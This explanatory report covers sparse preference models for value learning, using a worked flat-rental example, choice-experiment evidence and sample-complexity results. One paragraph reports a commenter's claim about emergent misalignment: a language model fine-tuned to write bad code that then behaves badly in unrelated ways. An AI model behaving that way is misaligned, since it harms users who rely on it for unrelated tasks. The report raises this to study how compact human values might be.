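# Learning which few factors a person cares about: sparse preference models in value learning

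## What does it mean to say that only a few of many possible factors matter to a person?

Value learning is AI research that tries to build systems which learn what people want and act on it, instead of pursuing a goal their programmers wrote down. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala calls such systems hypothetical and argues that researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of the human values the systems are supposed to learn. *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's agent holds a pool of possible utility functions, assigns each a probability based on the agent's interactions so far, and chooses actions by their expected value across the pool.

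*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) argues that superintelligent machines should learn human values because goals simple enough to write down tend to omit much of what people care about. The same difficulty arises on a much smaller scale whenever software has to choose something for one person, such as a phone, a flat or a way of explaining a diagnosis. The options differ in dozens of ways, and nobody has told the software which differences matter to that person. Sparse preference models start from the guess that only a handful do.

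### Scoring two flats

A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists usually call it a "utility function", and Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) note in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that the two terms are often interchangeable. Gérard Debreu proved that such a function exists if the person can rank any two outcomes and the rankings are never circular and are continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in an outcome do not reverse a firm preference.

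Suppose a person is looking for a flat to rent. A listings site could describe every flat by 30 properties, such as the rent, how quiet the place is, the hours of daylight, the floor, the lift, the balcony, the age of the kitchen and the walk to the tram. Each is a candidate factor, meaning a property of an outcome that somebody might care about. This person cares about rent, quiet and daylight, and none of the other 27.

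The linear sparse utility model turns that description into arithmetic. It gives each of the d candidate factors a weight, a number for how strongly and in which direction the factor moves the person's preference, and adds up the products:

U(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, for j from 1 to d,

where xⱼ is the flat's value on factor j and wⱼ is the weight of that factor. A weight of zero means that the factor does not matter. The factors with non-zero weights make up the relevant set, and the model is sparse when the size of that set, k, is much smaller than d. Here d is 30 and k is 3. Suppose the tenant's weights are the ones below.

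| Factor | Weight | Flat A | Adds to A | Flat B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, per £100 a month | −1.0 | £1,100 | −11.0 | £900 | −9.0 |
| Quiet, per point on a scale of 0 to 10 | +0.5 | 8 | +4.0 | 3 | +1.5 |
| Daylight, per hour a day | +0.4 | 6 | +2.4 | 4 | +1.6 |
| Balcony | 0 | no | 0 | yes | 0 |
| The other 26 factors | 0 | various | 0 | various | 0 |
| Utility | | | −4.6 | | −5.9 |

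Flat A comes out ahead by 1.3. The balcony in flat B does nothing for it, and neither would a new kitchen.

An AI that helps the tenant sees none of these weights. What it may see is a comparison, that is, her choice between two options. People choose inconsistently, because they misread a listing or get tired, so the model needs a rule that links utility to the probability of a choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which makes the probability of choosing A over B the logistic function of the utility difference:

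P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

When two options have equal utility, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73 per cent chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95. The two flats total −4.6 and −5.9, which gives the better one a 79 per cent chance, so about one time in five the tenant would pick the flat that suits her less. Because the formula uses only the difference, the totals mean nothing on their own, and a factor on which both flats are alike does not affect the choice.

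Yao and colleagues divide the difference by a constant σ, which represents how random the choices are. With σ at 2, the tenant picks flat A only 66 per cent of the time. Halving all her weights instead would give the same figure, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a person with mild preferences from a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly. They can still show the ratios between weights. This tenant would pay £50 a month for one more point of quiet and £40 for one more hour of daylight, however careless she is.

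A weighted sum is a crude model of a person's preferences. It implies, for instance, that an hour of daylight is worth as much in a noisy flat as in a silent one. Yao and colleagues handle such complications before computing the sum. A fixed function, the feature map, turns each option into a list of numbers, and the linear rule is applied to that list. A designer who suspects that noise matters only at night can add "noise at night" to the list. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it makes the list longer and relies on the judgment of whoever wrote it.

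### Which factors, in which direction, and how much

An AI that starts with the 30 candidate factors has to learn three things about the tenant. The first is which factors are in her relevant set. There are 4,060 ways to pick three factors out of 30, and more than a billion possible sets if the AI does not know that the number is three. The second is the direction of each weight. The AI can assume that she prefers lower rent, but some people want the top floor and others the ground floor. The third is the size of each weight, which determines how much of one factor she would give up for another.

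The linear model represents all of this with one signed number, so it is easy to overlook that these are separate questions. A person can answer some of them far more easily than others. "Does the floor matter to you?" is a question about relevance, or whether a factor counts at all. The answer to "Would you rather have flat A or flat B?" depends on all of the questions at once.

Even a capable learner can do badly at finding the few factors that matter. Soares imagines a system that has learned from labelled examples and now asks its programmers about whatever the examples left open. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and it asks whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. The order of importance is obvious to a human, but the examples may not make it obvious to the system.

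*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can discover a user's preferences by asking, represents the unknowns separately. Its preference profile records what matters to one person in one task as a set of triples. Each triple contains an attribute, the value that the person wants on it, and an importance weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the direction of a preference depends only on the value and its strength only on the weight.

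To write the tenant's profile in this form, one has to put her factors on a common scale first, because the size of a raw weight depends on the units. Measure rent in single pounds and its weight shrinks from −1.0 to −0.01, though she cares about it as much as before. Suppose the flats on offer range over £600 in rent, the full ten points in quiet and eight hours in daylight. Crossing those ranges changes her utility by 6.0, 5.0 and 3.2, and dividing each by the total gives

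(rent, low, 0.42), (quiet, high, 0.35), (daylight, high, 0.23).

The benchmark deals with explanations. In one example, the relevant attributes of a medical answer are empathy and technical jargon. One patient cares most about empathy and plain language, while another wants the jargon and doesn't care about empathy. In a third case, a user called Alice wants a lot of jargon when she is revising for an exam but very little when she is facing a medical emergency herself. Jargon matters to her in both situations, but she wants opposite amounts of it.

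Triples can also express a preference for a middle value, which a single signed weight cannot. A person may want a moderate amount of jargon, or a flat on the second floor rather than the ground floor or the tenth. A linear weight on "floor" always favours going further in one direction. The remedy is again to change the list, here by replacing "floor" with "distance from the second floor".

The example of the two patients is slightly ambiguous. Li and colleagues say that both share the same relevant attributes, yet one of them does not care about empathy. In the linear model, that patient's weight on empathy is zero, so empathy is outside the relevant set. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, avoid the problem by giving every criterion an explicit value for indifference. This is useful in practice because, when a profile leaves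 a factor out, the person may have been asked and not care about it, or may never have been asked.

How many factors count as few depends on the length of the list. Bose and colleagues filtered the benchmark's tasks to keep the preferences specific to each task, which left 20 to 30 criteria per task, of which a simulated user cares about two to four on average. By contrast, an unfiltered profile from Li and colleagues gives a simulated 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi 23 weighted attributes for a single school-competition problem about percentages. The attributes range from explanation depth to gardening analogies, and none carries more than about 5 per cent of the total weight. Caring about 23 attributes would be sparse if the list had thousands, but not if it had 30.

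### Few in this decision, few for this person, few for anyone

"Only a few factors matter" can mean that few matter in the decision at hand, that few matter across all of this person's decisions, or that few matter across all people. Each claim implies the ones before it, but not the ones after it. The tenant may weigh three factors when she picks a flat, three others when she picks a doctor and three more when she considers a job, so after a hundred kinds of decision her list could have 300 entries. Likewise, a thousand tenants who each weigh three factors in a flat may together use all 30.

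Most work on sparse preferences makes the modest claim that only a few factors matter in the decision at hand. Yao and colleagues limit the claim to "a given context". For example, a buyer may choose a smartphone by price, camera and interface design and pay little attention to where the factory is. Li and colleagues define relevance separately for each task, so visualization and analogies may matter in an explanation of physics while ethical context does not. Bose and colleagues also let the relevant criteria vary by task, and add that the same user may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology.

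Which claim a short relevant set expresses depends on whose choices, in which decisions, supply the data, not on the formula for U. If one set of weights is fitted to the tenant's choices among flats, a sparse result is about her choices among flats. Developers of language models commonly fit one reward function to the judgements of many annotators. A sparse result then means that few factors drive the annotators' judgements taken together, which is much closer to the claim about everyone.

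Soares opposes the claim that people in general value only a few things. He takes up Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex and fragile: they do not derive from anything simple, and a failure along one dimension could destroy most of what is valuable. If that is right, value learning has to capture many dimensions. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, a LessWrong essay, leans the other way. It argues that evolved agents with limited capacity compress their objectives through a narrow channel, though that channel may still carry a mixture of many factors. The tenant could choose a flat by three factors even if humanity values thousands of things, so this dispute does not affect the claim about her.

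If only a few factors mattered across all people, a designer could write one list for everyone. If only a few mattered to each person, an assistant could learn the tenant's list over a few months and reuse it for her next decision. If we know only that few factors matter in each decision, the assistant has to search for the relevant ones again whenever she brings it a new kind of task. This problem is called cold start, where the AI has no earlier data about the person or about the kind of task. Bose and colleagues point out that it recurs even for users with a long history, whenever a new task depends on preferences that didn't come up in their earlier conversations.

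### Why the learning is interactive

So far the AI has only watched the tenant choose. It can also ask her questions and show her flats, and she can reply, object or explain. The standard model of this interaction is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The game specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, how actions change the state, and a reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. Both players then act and observe each other's actions. In the flat search, θ is the list of 30 weights. Because the assistant and the tenant share a reward, the assistant has a reason to find out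 what she wants, and she has a reason to help it.

Passive watching is a poor substitute, as a toy example from the same paper shows. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially thought every θ equally likely, and assumes she is only maximising the value of her own items, now estimates θ at 0.75 on average and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that takes this as a sign that her preference is slight makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is therefore better for her, even though it doesn't reflect her slight preference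 for paperclips, provided the robot interprets her choice as a message.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) contrast the assistance game with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method that trains an assistant to produce responses that human annotators rate highly. They argue that rating responses one turn at a time gives the assistant little reason to stay uncertain about a user's goal or to ask a clarifying question. Their assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan. In one episode, it builds the walls too high and the human breaks a single block. The assistant learns about θ from this ordinary move in the game, infers the right height, and removes the other surplus blocks.

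The original definition keeps θ fixed, which suits a tenant whose taste doesn't change during the search. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins and does not depend on what the players do. In both versions the human sees the current θ, whereas a real tenant may not know how much weight she gives to quiet until she has lived above a tram line for a month.

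## Is it true that few factors matter?

The tenant who cares about three factors out of 30 is a made-up example. To find out how many factors real people use, economists and marketing researchers run choice experiments. A respondent sees two or more options described by the same short list of attributes, which are what this report calls candidate factors. She picks the option she prefers, then repeats this with different attribute values, often eight or ten times. When a respondent ignores at least one attribute, researchers call it attribute non-attendance.

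### How many people ignore something

In one of the first studies of the subject, Hensher, Rose and Greene (2005) interviewed commuters about alternative trips, asked each person which attributes they had ignored, and set that person's weights on those attributes to zero. This lowered the estimates of what commuters would pay for a better trip. Lew and Whitehead, in *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, explain that instead of asking, researchers can use a statistical model to infer from the choices alone who ignored what, or use an eye tracker to record which attributes a person looks at. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (2018) used eye tracking in two laboratory experiments, with 109 and 117 participants, and found that people skipped individual attributes.

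*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites Petrolia and Hwang's review of 32 articles. On average, 47 per cent of respondents attended to every attribute, 42 per cent ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30 per cent ignored cost. Results varied widely between studies, with the share of respondents who attended to every attribute ranging from 6 to 100 per cent.

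Even if nearly half of respondents use the whole list, these surveys may understate how sparse preferences are, because the lists are short. They usually contain a few attributes that researchers picked because they expected them to matter. Someone who uses all six attributes in a survey about flats may still use only six of the 30 that a listings site could show her. Some evidence also suggests that people ignore more attributes as the list grows. According to Lew and Whitehead, Hensher found in 2006 that respondents ignored more attributes in more complex surveys, and the number of attributes per option was one of his measures of complexity.

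Some of the high figures are hard to believe as facts about what people value. Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues (2009), in *Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation*, studied preferences for Irish landscapes, and their results imply that 90 per cent of respondents ignored cost. If this were literally true of their values, those people would pay any sum for a slightly nicer view. It is more likely that they ignored cost because they didn't actually have to pay in the survey.

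Hindsley and colleagues' own two case studies have a different problem. They sort respondents into a class that uses all the attributes and a class that uses none. The second class contains 24 per cent of the 906 people who voted on plans for a Florida estuary, and 45 per cent of the 485 anglers who chose between fishing trips. In the model, people in this class choose at random, which is a sign of boredom or haste and little evidence of whether they care about only a few things.

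### Zero, or merely small?

Most of these estimates come from a model in which a person's weight on an attribute is either zero or a single nonzero value shared by everyone else. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this model overestimates how many people have zero weight. If true weights range from strong to weak, a person with a weak weight may be closer to zero than to the shared value, so the model classifies her as ignoring the attribute.

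Hess and colleagues tested this on British commuters. In one survey, 368 rail and bus passengers each made ten choices among three trips. In another, 996 rail passengers each made eight. They first fitted the two-value model, and then one in which a person's weight is either zero or drawn from a continuous distribution that includes weak preferences.

| Survey | Attribute | Share ignoring it, two-value model | Share ignoring it, weak preferences allowed |
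|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus | Travel time | 53% | 0% |
| | Fare | 44% | 0% |
| | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| | Frequency of delays | 74% | 0% |
| | Average length of delays | 81% | 48% |
| | Free text messages about delays | 76% | 60% |
| Rail only | Travel time | 42% | 11% |
| | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| | Reserved seat | 37% | 19% |
| | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| | Flexible ticket | 91% | 82% |

The second model also fits the choices better. In an intermediate version that estimated both values freely, the lower weight on fare in the first survey was about a fourteenth of the higher one, but clearly not zero. This is the best evidence here against taking zeros literally. Some zeros remain, mostly on extras such as wifi.

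A list of 30 properties of a flat contains many more extras than essentials, which supports the sparse model, though perhaps only to a degree. If rent, quiet and daylight matter to everyone, and each of the other 27 factors matters to 20 per cent of tenants, as wifi does to rail passengers, the average tenant has eight or nine relevant factors. If each extra matters to 40 per cent, as the text messages do, the average is about 14, which is nearly half the list and too many to call sparse.

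Small weights can also add up. Flat A beat flat B by 1.3. Suppose the 27 factors we weighted at zero are each worth 0.05 to the tenant. One of them would shift an even choice from 50 to 51 per cent, so an assistant could safely ignore it. If all 27 favoured flat B, they would add up to 1.35 and reverse the ranking. If each favoured one flat or the other at random, the net effect would typically be about 0.26, and flat A would almost always stay ahead. Treating weak preferences as zero is therefore a decent approximation unless many of them favour the same option.

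Asking people which attributes they ignored doesn't settle whether few factors matter. Hess and Hensher, in a 2010 study that Lew and Whitehead describe, estimated separate weights for people who said they had ignored an attribute. Those weights were generally smaller than other people's, but not zero. Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe (2016), in *Joint Use of Attribute Importance Rankings and Non-attendance Data in Choice Experiments*, found the same among Lebanese consumers choosing food with safety certificates. People who say they ignored an attribute often seem to mean that it mattered little to them. One possible explanation is that many surveys ask only once, at the end, and a respondent may have used the attribute in some choices but not others.

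### A different subset for each person

The two-value model also has a practical limit. With K attributes, a person might use any of 2^K combinations, and the full model needs a class of people for each. Six attributes give 64 classes, and each further attribute doubles the number.

Gilbride, Allenby and Brazell (2006), in *Models for Heterogeneous Variable Selection*, avoided listing the classes by giving every person her own switch for every attribute. In the notation of the flat example, person i's weight on factor j is

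wᵢⱼ = τᵢⱼλᵢⱼ,

where τᵢⱼ is 1 if the factor is in her relevant set and 0 (or nearly 0) if it is not, and λᵢⱼ is the strength of her preference if the switch is on. Strengths come from a bell curve across the population, which lets the model borrow information from other respondents when one person has made only ten choices. This is close to the sparse utility model, and it separates the question of whether a factor matters from the question of how much.

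A single bell curve may describe the strengths badly, and the switches may then compensate for the poor fit, which is Hess's objection again. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *Heterogeneous variable selection in nonlinear panel data models*, replaced the single curve with a flexible mixture of bell curves and a faster algorithm that they say can handle 50 to 100 variables. In simulations where some people truly had zero weights, the mixture without switches spread those weights over an interval around zero, while the mixture with switches recovered the zeros. When they applied the full model to a real experiment on food choices, they still found substantial non-attendance, alongside a skewed spread of strengths, and the model predicted choices better than simpler versions. Exact zeros therefore still seem to occur when the strengths are modelled flexibly, but at lower rates than the early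 studies claimed.

### Ignoring a factor to save effort

A zero in the data can mean that the person doesn't care about the factor, or that she cares but didn't bother to check it. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues asked respondents why they had ignored attributes. Some said the attribute made no difference to them, but the reasons varied enough that Alemu and colleagues concluded researchers should not automatically set an ignored attribute's weight to zero.

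Xavier Gabaix's *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes how effort can produce zeros in someone who cares about everything. Before deciding, the person chooses how much attention m to pay to each factor, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (take it fully into account). In the simplest case, where the factors vary independently, she minimises

½(1 − m)²s² + κm.

The first term is the expected loss from neglecting the factor, which depends on s². This is large when the factor varies a lot and the best decision is sensitive to it. The second term is a penalty of κ per unit of attention. The solution is m = 1 − κ/s², or zero if that is negative. With κ at 1, a factor with s² of 4 gets three-quarters of full attention, and a factor with s² of 0.5 gets none. Because the penalty can reduce attention to exactly zero, the person decides as if her preferences were sparse even though her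 true weights are not.

Hensher's finding that people ignore more factors when choices are more complex fits this account, since a taste for wifi should not depend on the length of the questionnaire. The difference matters a great deal for an AI that learns from choices. If the tenant skipped the energy rating because she had 40 listings to read, an assistant that copies her zero weight on it will keep ignoring her heating bills, even though it could easily check every rating.

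### The argument from a bottleneck in the brain

Surveys cover one kind of decision at a time, but *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* makes a claim about human motivation as a whole. Its author thinks evolution had to compress motivation so that a tiny genetic change could alter behaviour in a contained way. On this view, people's inconsistency is to be expected because the compression is lossy, and their values could not be learned without compression.

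The numbers come from a theorem that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. A system watches an expert act and tries to do as well as the expert, judged by a reward that it cannot see. The reward is a weighted sum of k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system falls short by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead rewards count, about 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives the following numbers of demonstrations.

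| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

In both rows, the larger number is about 177 times the smaller. The post rounds these results to 20 billion demonstrations and a factor of 200 and concludes that if complex values need at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

The theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, not a minimum, so it doesn't support "at least". A learner might manage with far fewer, and the theorem's own assumptions allow a much smaller number. Each demonstration gives a noisy estimate of how much of every feature the expert collects. Abbeel and Ng keep the combined error over all k features small, which is where the factor k comes from. But they also assume that the sizes of the weights sum to no more than 1, so a weighted sum of the errors can't exceed the largest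 single error. Keeping that error small is therefore enough, which removes the k in front of the formula. For γ of 0.99, 12 million demonstrations are then enough for 10 features and 21 million for 1,000, so the ratio between them falls from 177 to less than 2.

The tolerance is also stricter than it looks. The author calls ε = 0.1 a 10 per cent tolerance, but ε is measured against a total reward that can reach 100 when γ is 0.99. Allowing a shortfall of a tenth of that maximum would cut the original 21 billion to about 2 million. The author says he is confident in the direction but not in the numbers. But the direction depends on the gap between the columns, and most of that gap comes from how Abbeel and Ng proved their theorem.

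The calculation also doesn't test sparsity, because k in the theorem is the length of the whole list. A person with three non-zero weights on a list of 1,000 belongs in the same right-hand column as someone who cares about all 1,000. The post proposes testing sparsity directly by counting how many comparisons it takes before adding more stops improving predictions of a person's choices. With about ten dimensions, the author expects the improvement to level off at around 150 comparisons.

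One commenter cited emergent misalignment as support. Training a language model on a narrow fault, such as writing bad code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, and one or a few directions in the model's internal vectors often control this. The commenter suggested that morality may therefore take up very little room. Another reader objected that the model probably has a single direction for "elephant" too, yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already represents what an elephant is. The first commenter largely agreed. Someone, apparently the author, accepted in a short reply that each dimension can have a long description, "but not arbitrarily high".

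I think the objection succeeds against the claim that human values are simple, but not against the claim that few factors matter to the tenant. "Quiet" is a complicated idea that involves neighbours, trams and her bedtime, but if the assistant already has that idea, it only has to learn one weight for it.

### Evidence that looks relevant and isn't

One of the post's supporting sources, *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), compares a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a version tuned to follow instructions. Chaudhury ran both on 80 pairs of responses that people had ranked, copied one layer's internal activity at a time from the tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original towards the preferred response. He then used LASSO, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, to see which layers predicted the effect. Only one of the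 16 layers, layer 8, kept a non-zero coefficient.

That result shows sparsity across layers, but a single layer can represent many factors. Each layer of this model passes on a vector of 2,048 numbers, which could carry rent, quiet, daylight and hundreds of other things at once. The result would look the same whether the people who ranked the responses cared about two properties or two hundred. The evidence is also limited, as Chaudhury acknowledges, because it comes from one pair of models and a small sample from one dataset. He also found that four components of a layer's activity reproduce nearly the full effect, but these components are shared patterns, and each can mix many factors. Studies that look for readable concepts in feedback data are more relevant to the question, and they find 5 to 10 such concepts.

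Benchmarks with simulated users are no better as evidence that people care about only a few factors. Bose and colleagues' simulated users have short lists of relevant factors, but the benchmark's construction and filtering determined their preferences. Good performance there shows that a method can exploit sparsity when it exists, but it doesn't show whether patients or pupils have such short lists.

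### What if human values are complex?

The bottleneck post contradicts Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex and fragile. His best-known example, from *Value Is Fragile* (2009), is boredom. A powerful mind with almost every human value except our dislike of repetition might work out the single best experience and then replay it forever. Very few people would list avoiding repetition among the things they care about, because ordinary life never lets them choose to repeat one experience endlessly.

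That last point explains how Yudkowsky can be right about people in general while the tenant still chooses by three factors. Every flat on the site has breathable air and a front door that locks, so neither affects her choice, however much she would mind losing them. A person's values can therefore be complex even if each decision depends on only a few factors. The bottleneck post's claim can't be reconciled with complex values in this way, because it is about human motivation as a whole.

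Whether a few factors are enough depends on who sets the options. Consider a renter who chooses flats by price, noise and light. An assistant that picks from existing listings can consider only those three factors and rely on builders and housing law to have provided the other things she would mind losing. An assistant that designs a flat from scratch around the same three factors might leave out something else she needs, such as a lock.

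## How can the relevant factors be inferred from a person's choices, and how much data does it take?

Suppose the tenant chooses flats only by rent, quiet and daylight, and the assistant has a record of her past choices between pairs of flats, each described by the same 30 candidate factors. To find the three that matter, the assistant has to rule out factors that match her choices by chance. If she has chosen between five pairs, and which flat in each pair has more of an irrelevant factor is random, there is a 2 in 32 chance that she picked the flat with more of it all five times or the flat with less of it all five times. On average, one or two of the 27 irrelevant factors will therefore match her choices perfectly. With 1,000 candidate factors, 995 of them irrelevant, about 62 will.

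Each further choice halves the number of irrelevant factors that match the person's choices by chance, so a list of factors twice as long needs only about one more choice to rule them out. This is the basic reason the data requirement can grow with the logarithm of the list's length instead of the length itself. Real choices are harder to use because people are inconsistent, so even a factor that matters won't match every choice.

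### A hard limit on the number of weights

The usual way to fit weights to choices is maximum likelihood, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry rule. With 30 free weights, almost all come out non-zero, because a small weight on a factor such as the balcony nearly always improves the fit a little.

The ℓ0-constrained estimator allows at most k non-zero weights (the ℓ0 "norm" of a list is the number of its non-zero entries). With 30 factors and k = 3, a program fits weights for each of the 4,060 possible sets of three factors and keeps the set that fits best. That is quick, but choosing five factors out of 1,000 gives about 8 trillion sets. Yao and colleagues treat this estimator as a benchmark for what is possible in theory, since computing it is intractable in general. The assistant must also know k or try several values.

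### A penalty on their total size

The ℓ1-regularised estimator replaces the limit with a price. It minimises

(average negative log-likelihood of the choices) + β × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where β sets how much a unit of weight costs. Standard algorithms solve this problem efficiently, and nobody has to know k.

An example shows why a penalty on the size of the weights can produce exact zeros. Suppose the tenant sees five pairs of flats that are alike except that one is on a high floor, coded 1, and the other on a low floor, coded 0. If she picks the high floor four times, maximum likelihood predicts a high-floor choice with 80 per cent probability, which corresponds to a weight of 1.39. A penalty with β at 0.2 lowers that prediction by 20 percentage points, to 60 per cent, and the weight falls to 0.41. If she picks the high floor only three times, the unpenalised prediction is 60 per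 cent. Subtracting 20 points would take it below 50 per cent, so the estimate stops at 50 per cent, where the weight is exactly zero.

By the same arithmetic, the penalty also shrinks the weights it does not set to zero. Statisticians often correct for this by using the penalty only to choose the factors and then refitting the weights of those factors without it.

The penalty should weaken as evidence accumulates, because chance patterns get smaller. In Yao and colleagues' theory, the penalty's strength, β, is proportional to 1/√n for n comparisons, so it should halve when the number of comparisons quadruples. The best β they found in simulations with 10 to 100,000 comparisons shrank at that rate.

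### An inclusion probability for each factor

Both estimators return a single set of factors without indicating how uncertain each one is. A Bayesian spike-and-slab prior lets us estimate that uncertainty. It works like the on-off switches in Gilbride's model of survey respondents. The spike is the probability that a factor's weight is exactly zero, and the slab is the distribution of values the weight may take otherwise. After each choice, Bayes' rule updates the factor's inclusion probability, the probability that it belongs to the relevant set.

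Take the floor again, with an inclusion probability of 0.1. To keep the sums short, suppose that if the floor matters, its weight is either +2 or −2, with equal chance. The tenant then chooses the high flat in all five pairs. With a weight of +2, each such choice has a probability of 0.881, and all five together have 0.530. With a weight of −2, the five have a probability of about 0.00002. If the floor doesn't matter, the probability is 1/32, or 0.031. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives

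- relevant, she likes high floors: 0.05 × 0.530 = 0.0265
- relevant, she likes low floors: 0.05 × 0.00002 ≈ 0
- irrelevant: 0.90 × 0.031 = 0.0281

so the new inclusion probability is 0.0265 / (0.0265 + 0.0281), or about 0.49. Had the assistant known from the start that the weight could only be positive, the whole 0.1 would have backed the right hypothesis, and the answer would be about 0.65. Rent is a factor of this kind, once the assistant counts cheapness as the higher value.

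| High-floor choices so far, all unanimous | Inclusion probability, direction unknown | Inclusion probability, direction known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

When the direction is unknown, the first choice doesn't change the inclusion probability, because either option is equally likely whether or not the person cares about the floor. The first choice is evidence only about direction. The inclusion probability starts to rise when the second choice agrees with the first.

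Inconsistent choices make a relevant factor harder to detect. If the tenant picks the high floor in four pairs out of five, the inclusion probability rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, and with three out of five it drops to 0.02. Weak preferences are also hard to detect. If the possible weights were +0.5 and −0.5, five unanimous choices would raise the probability from 0.10 to just 0.15. Larger differences between the options make weak preferences easier to detect. When two flats are four points apart in quiet, a weight of 0.5 per point has the same effect as a weight of 2 per point when they are one point apart.

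In practice, all the factors vary at once, and there are more than a billion possible sets of relevant factors, too many for the assistant to list. Programs usually estimate the probability that each factor is relevant by sampling. They switch one factor on or off at a time, with a probability that depends on the person's choices and on which other factors are on, and then count how often each factor was on.

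The starting value matters more as the list grows. An inclusion probability of 0.1 implies three relevant factors on a list of 30, but 100 on a list of 1,000. Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*, put a limit on how much worse a Bayesian learner can predict a sequence of choices than somebody who knew the best fixed weights in advance. They measure the shortfall in log-loss, which penalises a learner for giving a low probability to what then happens. With π as the inclusion probability, the part of their limit that depends on it is

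k ln(1/π) + (d − k) ln(1/(1 − π)).

For five relevant factors out of 1,000, this comes to 693 when π is 0.5, 116 when it is 0.1, and 31 when it is 0.005. Huggins and Tenenbaum strongly advise against the common habit of setting π to 0.5 regardless of how many candidate factors there are. They recommend lowering π as the number of candidates grows, so that the expected number of relevant factors stays the same.

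They also contrast this prior with the Bayesian version of the ℓ1 penalty, which gives each weight a prior sharply peaked around zero but no probability of being exactly zero. Their limit for that prior grows in proportion to the length of the list. They suspect that this limit can't be improved much, but they haven't proved it.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Yao and colleagues measure error as the squared gap between the estimated and true utility differences, averaged over the recorded comparisons. They assume the sparse linear model, a known choice rule such as Bradley-Terry, and bounds on the weights and the differences between options. Under these assumptions, the error falls with the number of comparisons n at the following rates.

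| Method | Error is roughly proportional to |
|---|---|
| Best possible without sparsity | d/n |
| Hard limit on the number of weights | (k/n) log(d/k) |
| ℓ1 penalty, in general | √((k/n) log d) |
| ℓ1 penalty, if the factors are distinct enough in the data | (k/n) log d |

They also proved that no method can improve on the hard limit's rate in the worst case. At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many comparisons. The general ℓ1 rate is much slower and requires four times as many.

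When d is 1,000 and k is 5, the sparse rate contains 5 ln 200, or about 26, in place of the 1,000 in the ordinary rate. Doubling the list to 2,000 factors raises the 26 by only 3.5. The tenant's search, with 3 relevant factors out of 30, benefits less, because 3 ln 10 is about 7, compared with 30 for the ordinary rate. If 14 factors were relevant to her, as some of the survey estimates would imply, the 7 would rise to about 11.

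The rates behind these figures leave out large constants, so the 26, for example, does not mean 26 comparisons. For Bradley-Terry choices with weights and differences scaled to a maximum length of 1, Yao and colleagues' values make the multiplier for the hard limit about 1,300. At 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed error for five factors out of 1,000 is about 38,000/n for n comparisons. On the same scale, an assistant that set every weight to zero would have an error of at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than that until there are about 38,000 comparisons. The guarantee is probably far too cautious for typical cases.

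A choice between two flats gives the assistant at most one bit of information, and identifying which five of 1,000 factors a person cares about takes about 43 bits. The assistant would therefore need at least about 43 choices to be sure of her relevant factors from choices alone, even if she were perfectly consistent and it asked ideal questions. For three factors out of 30, the minimum is 12.

Yao and colleagues tested the ℓ1 penalty on simulated people with 100 candidate factors, repeating each experiment 20 times. Its advantage over plain maximum likelihood was larger when fewer weights were non-zero, and clearest when there were few comparisons. These simulations drew every factor independently, which favours the method.

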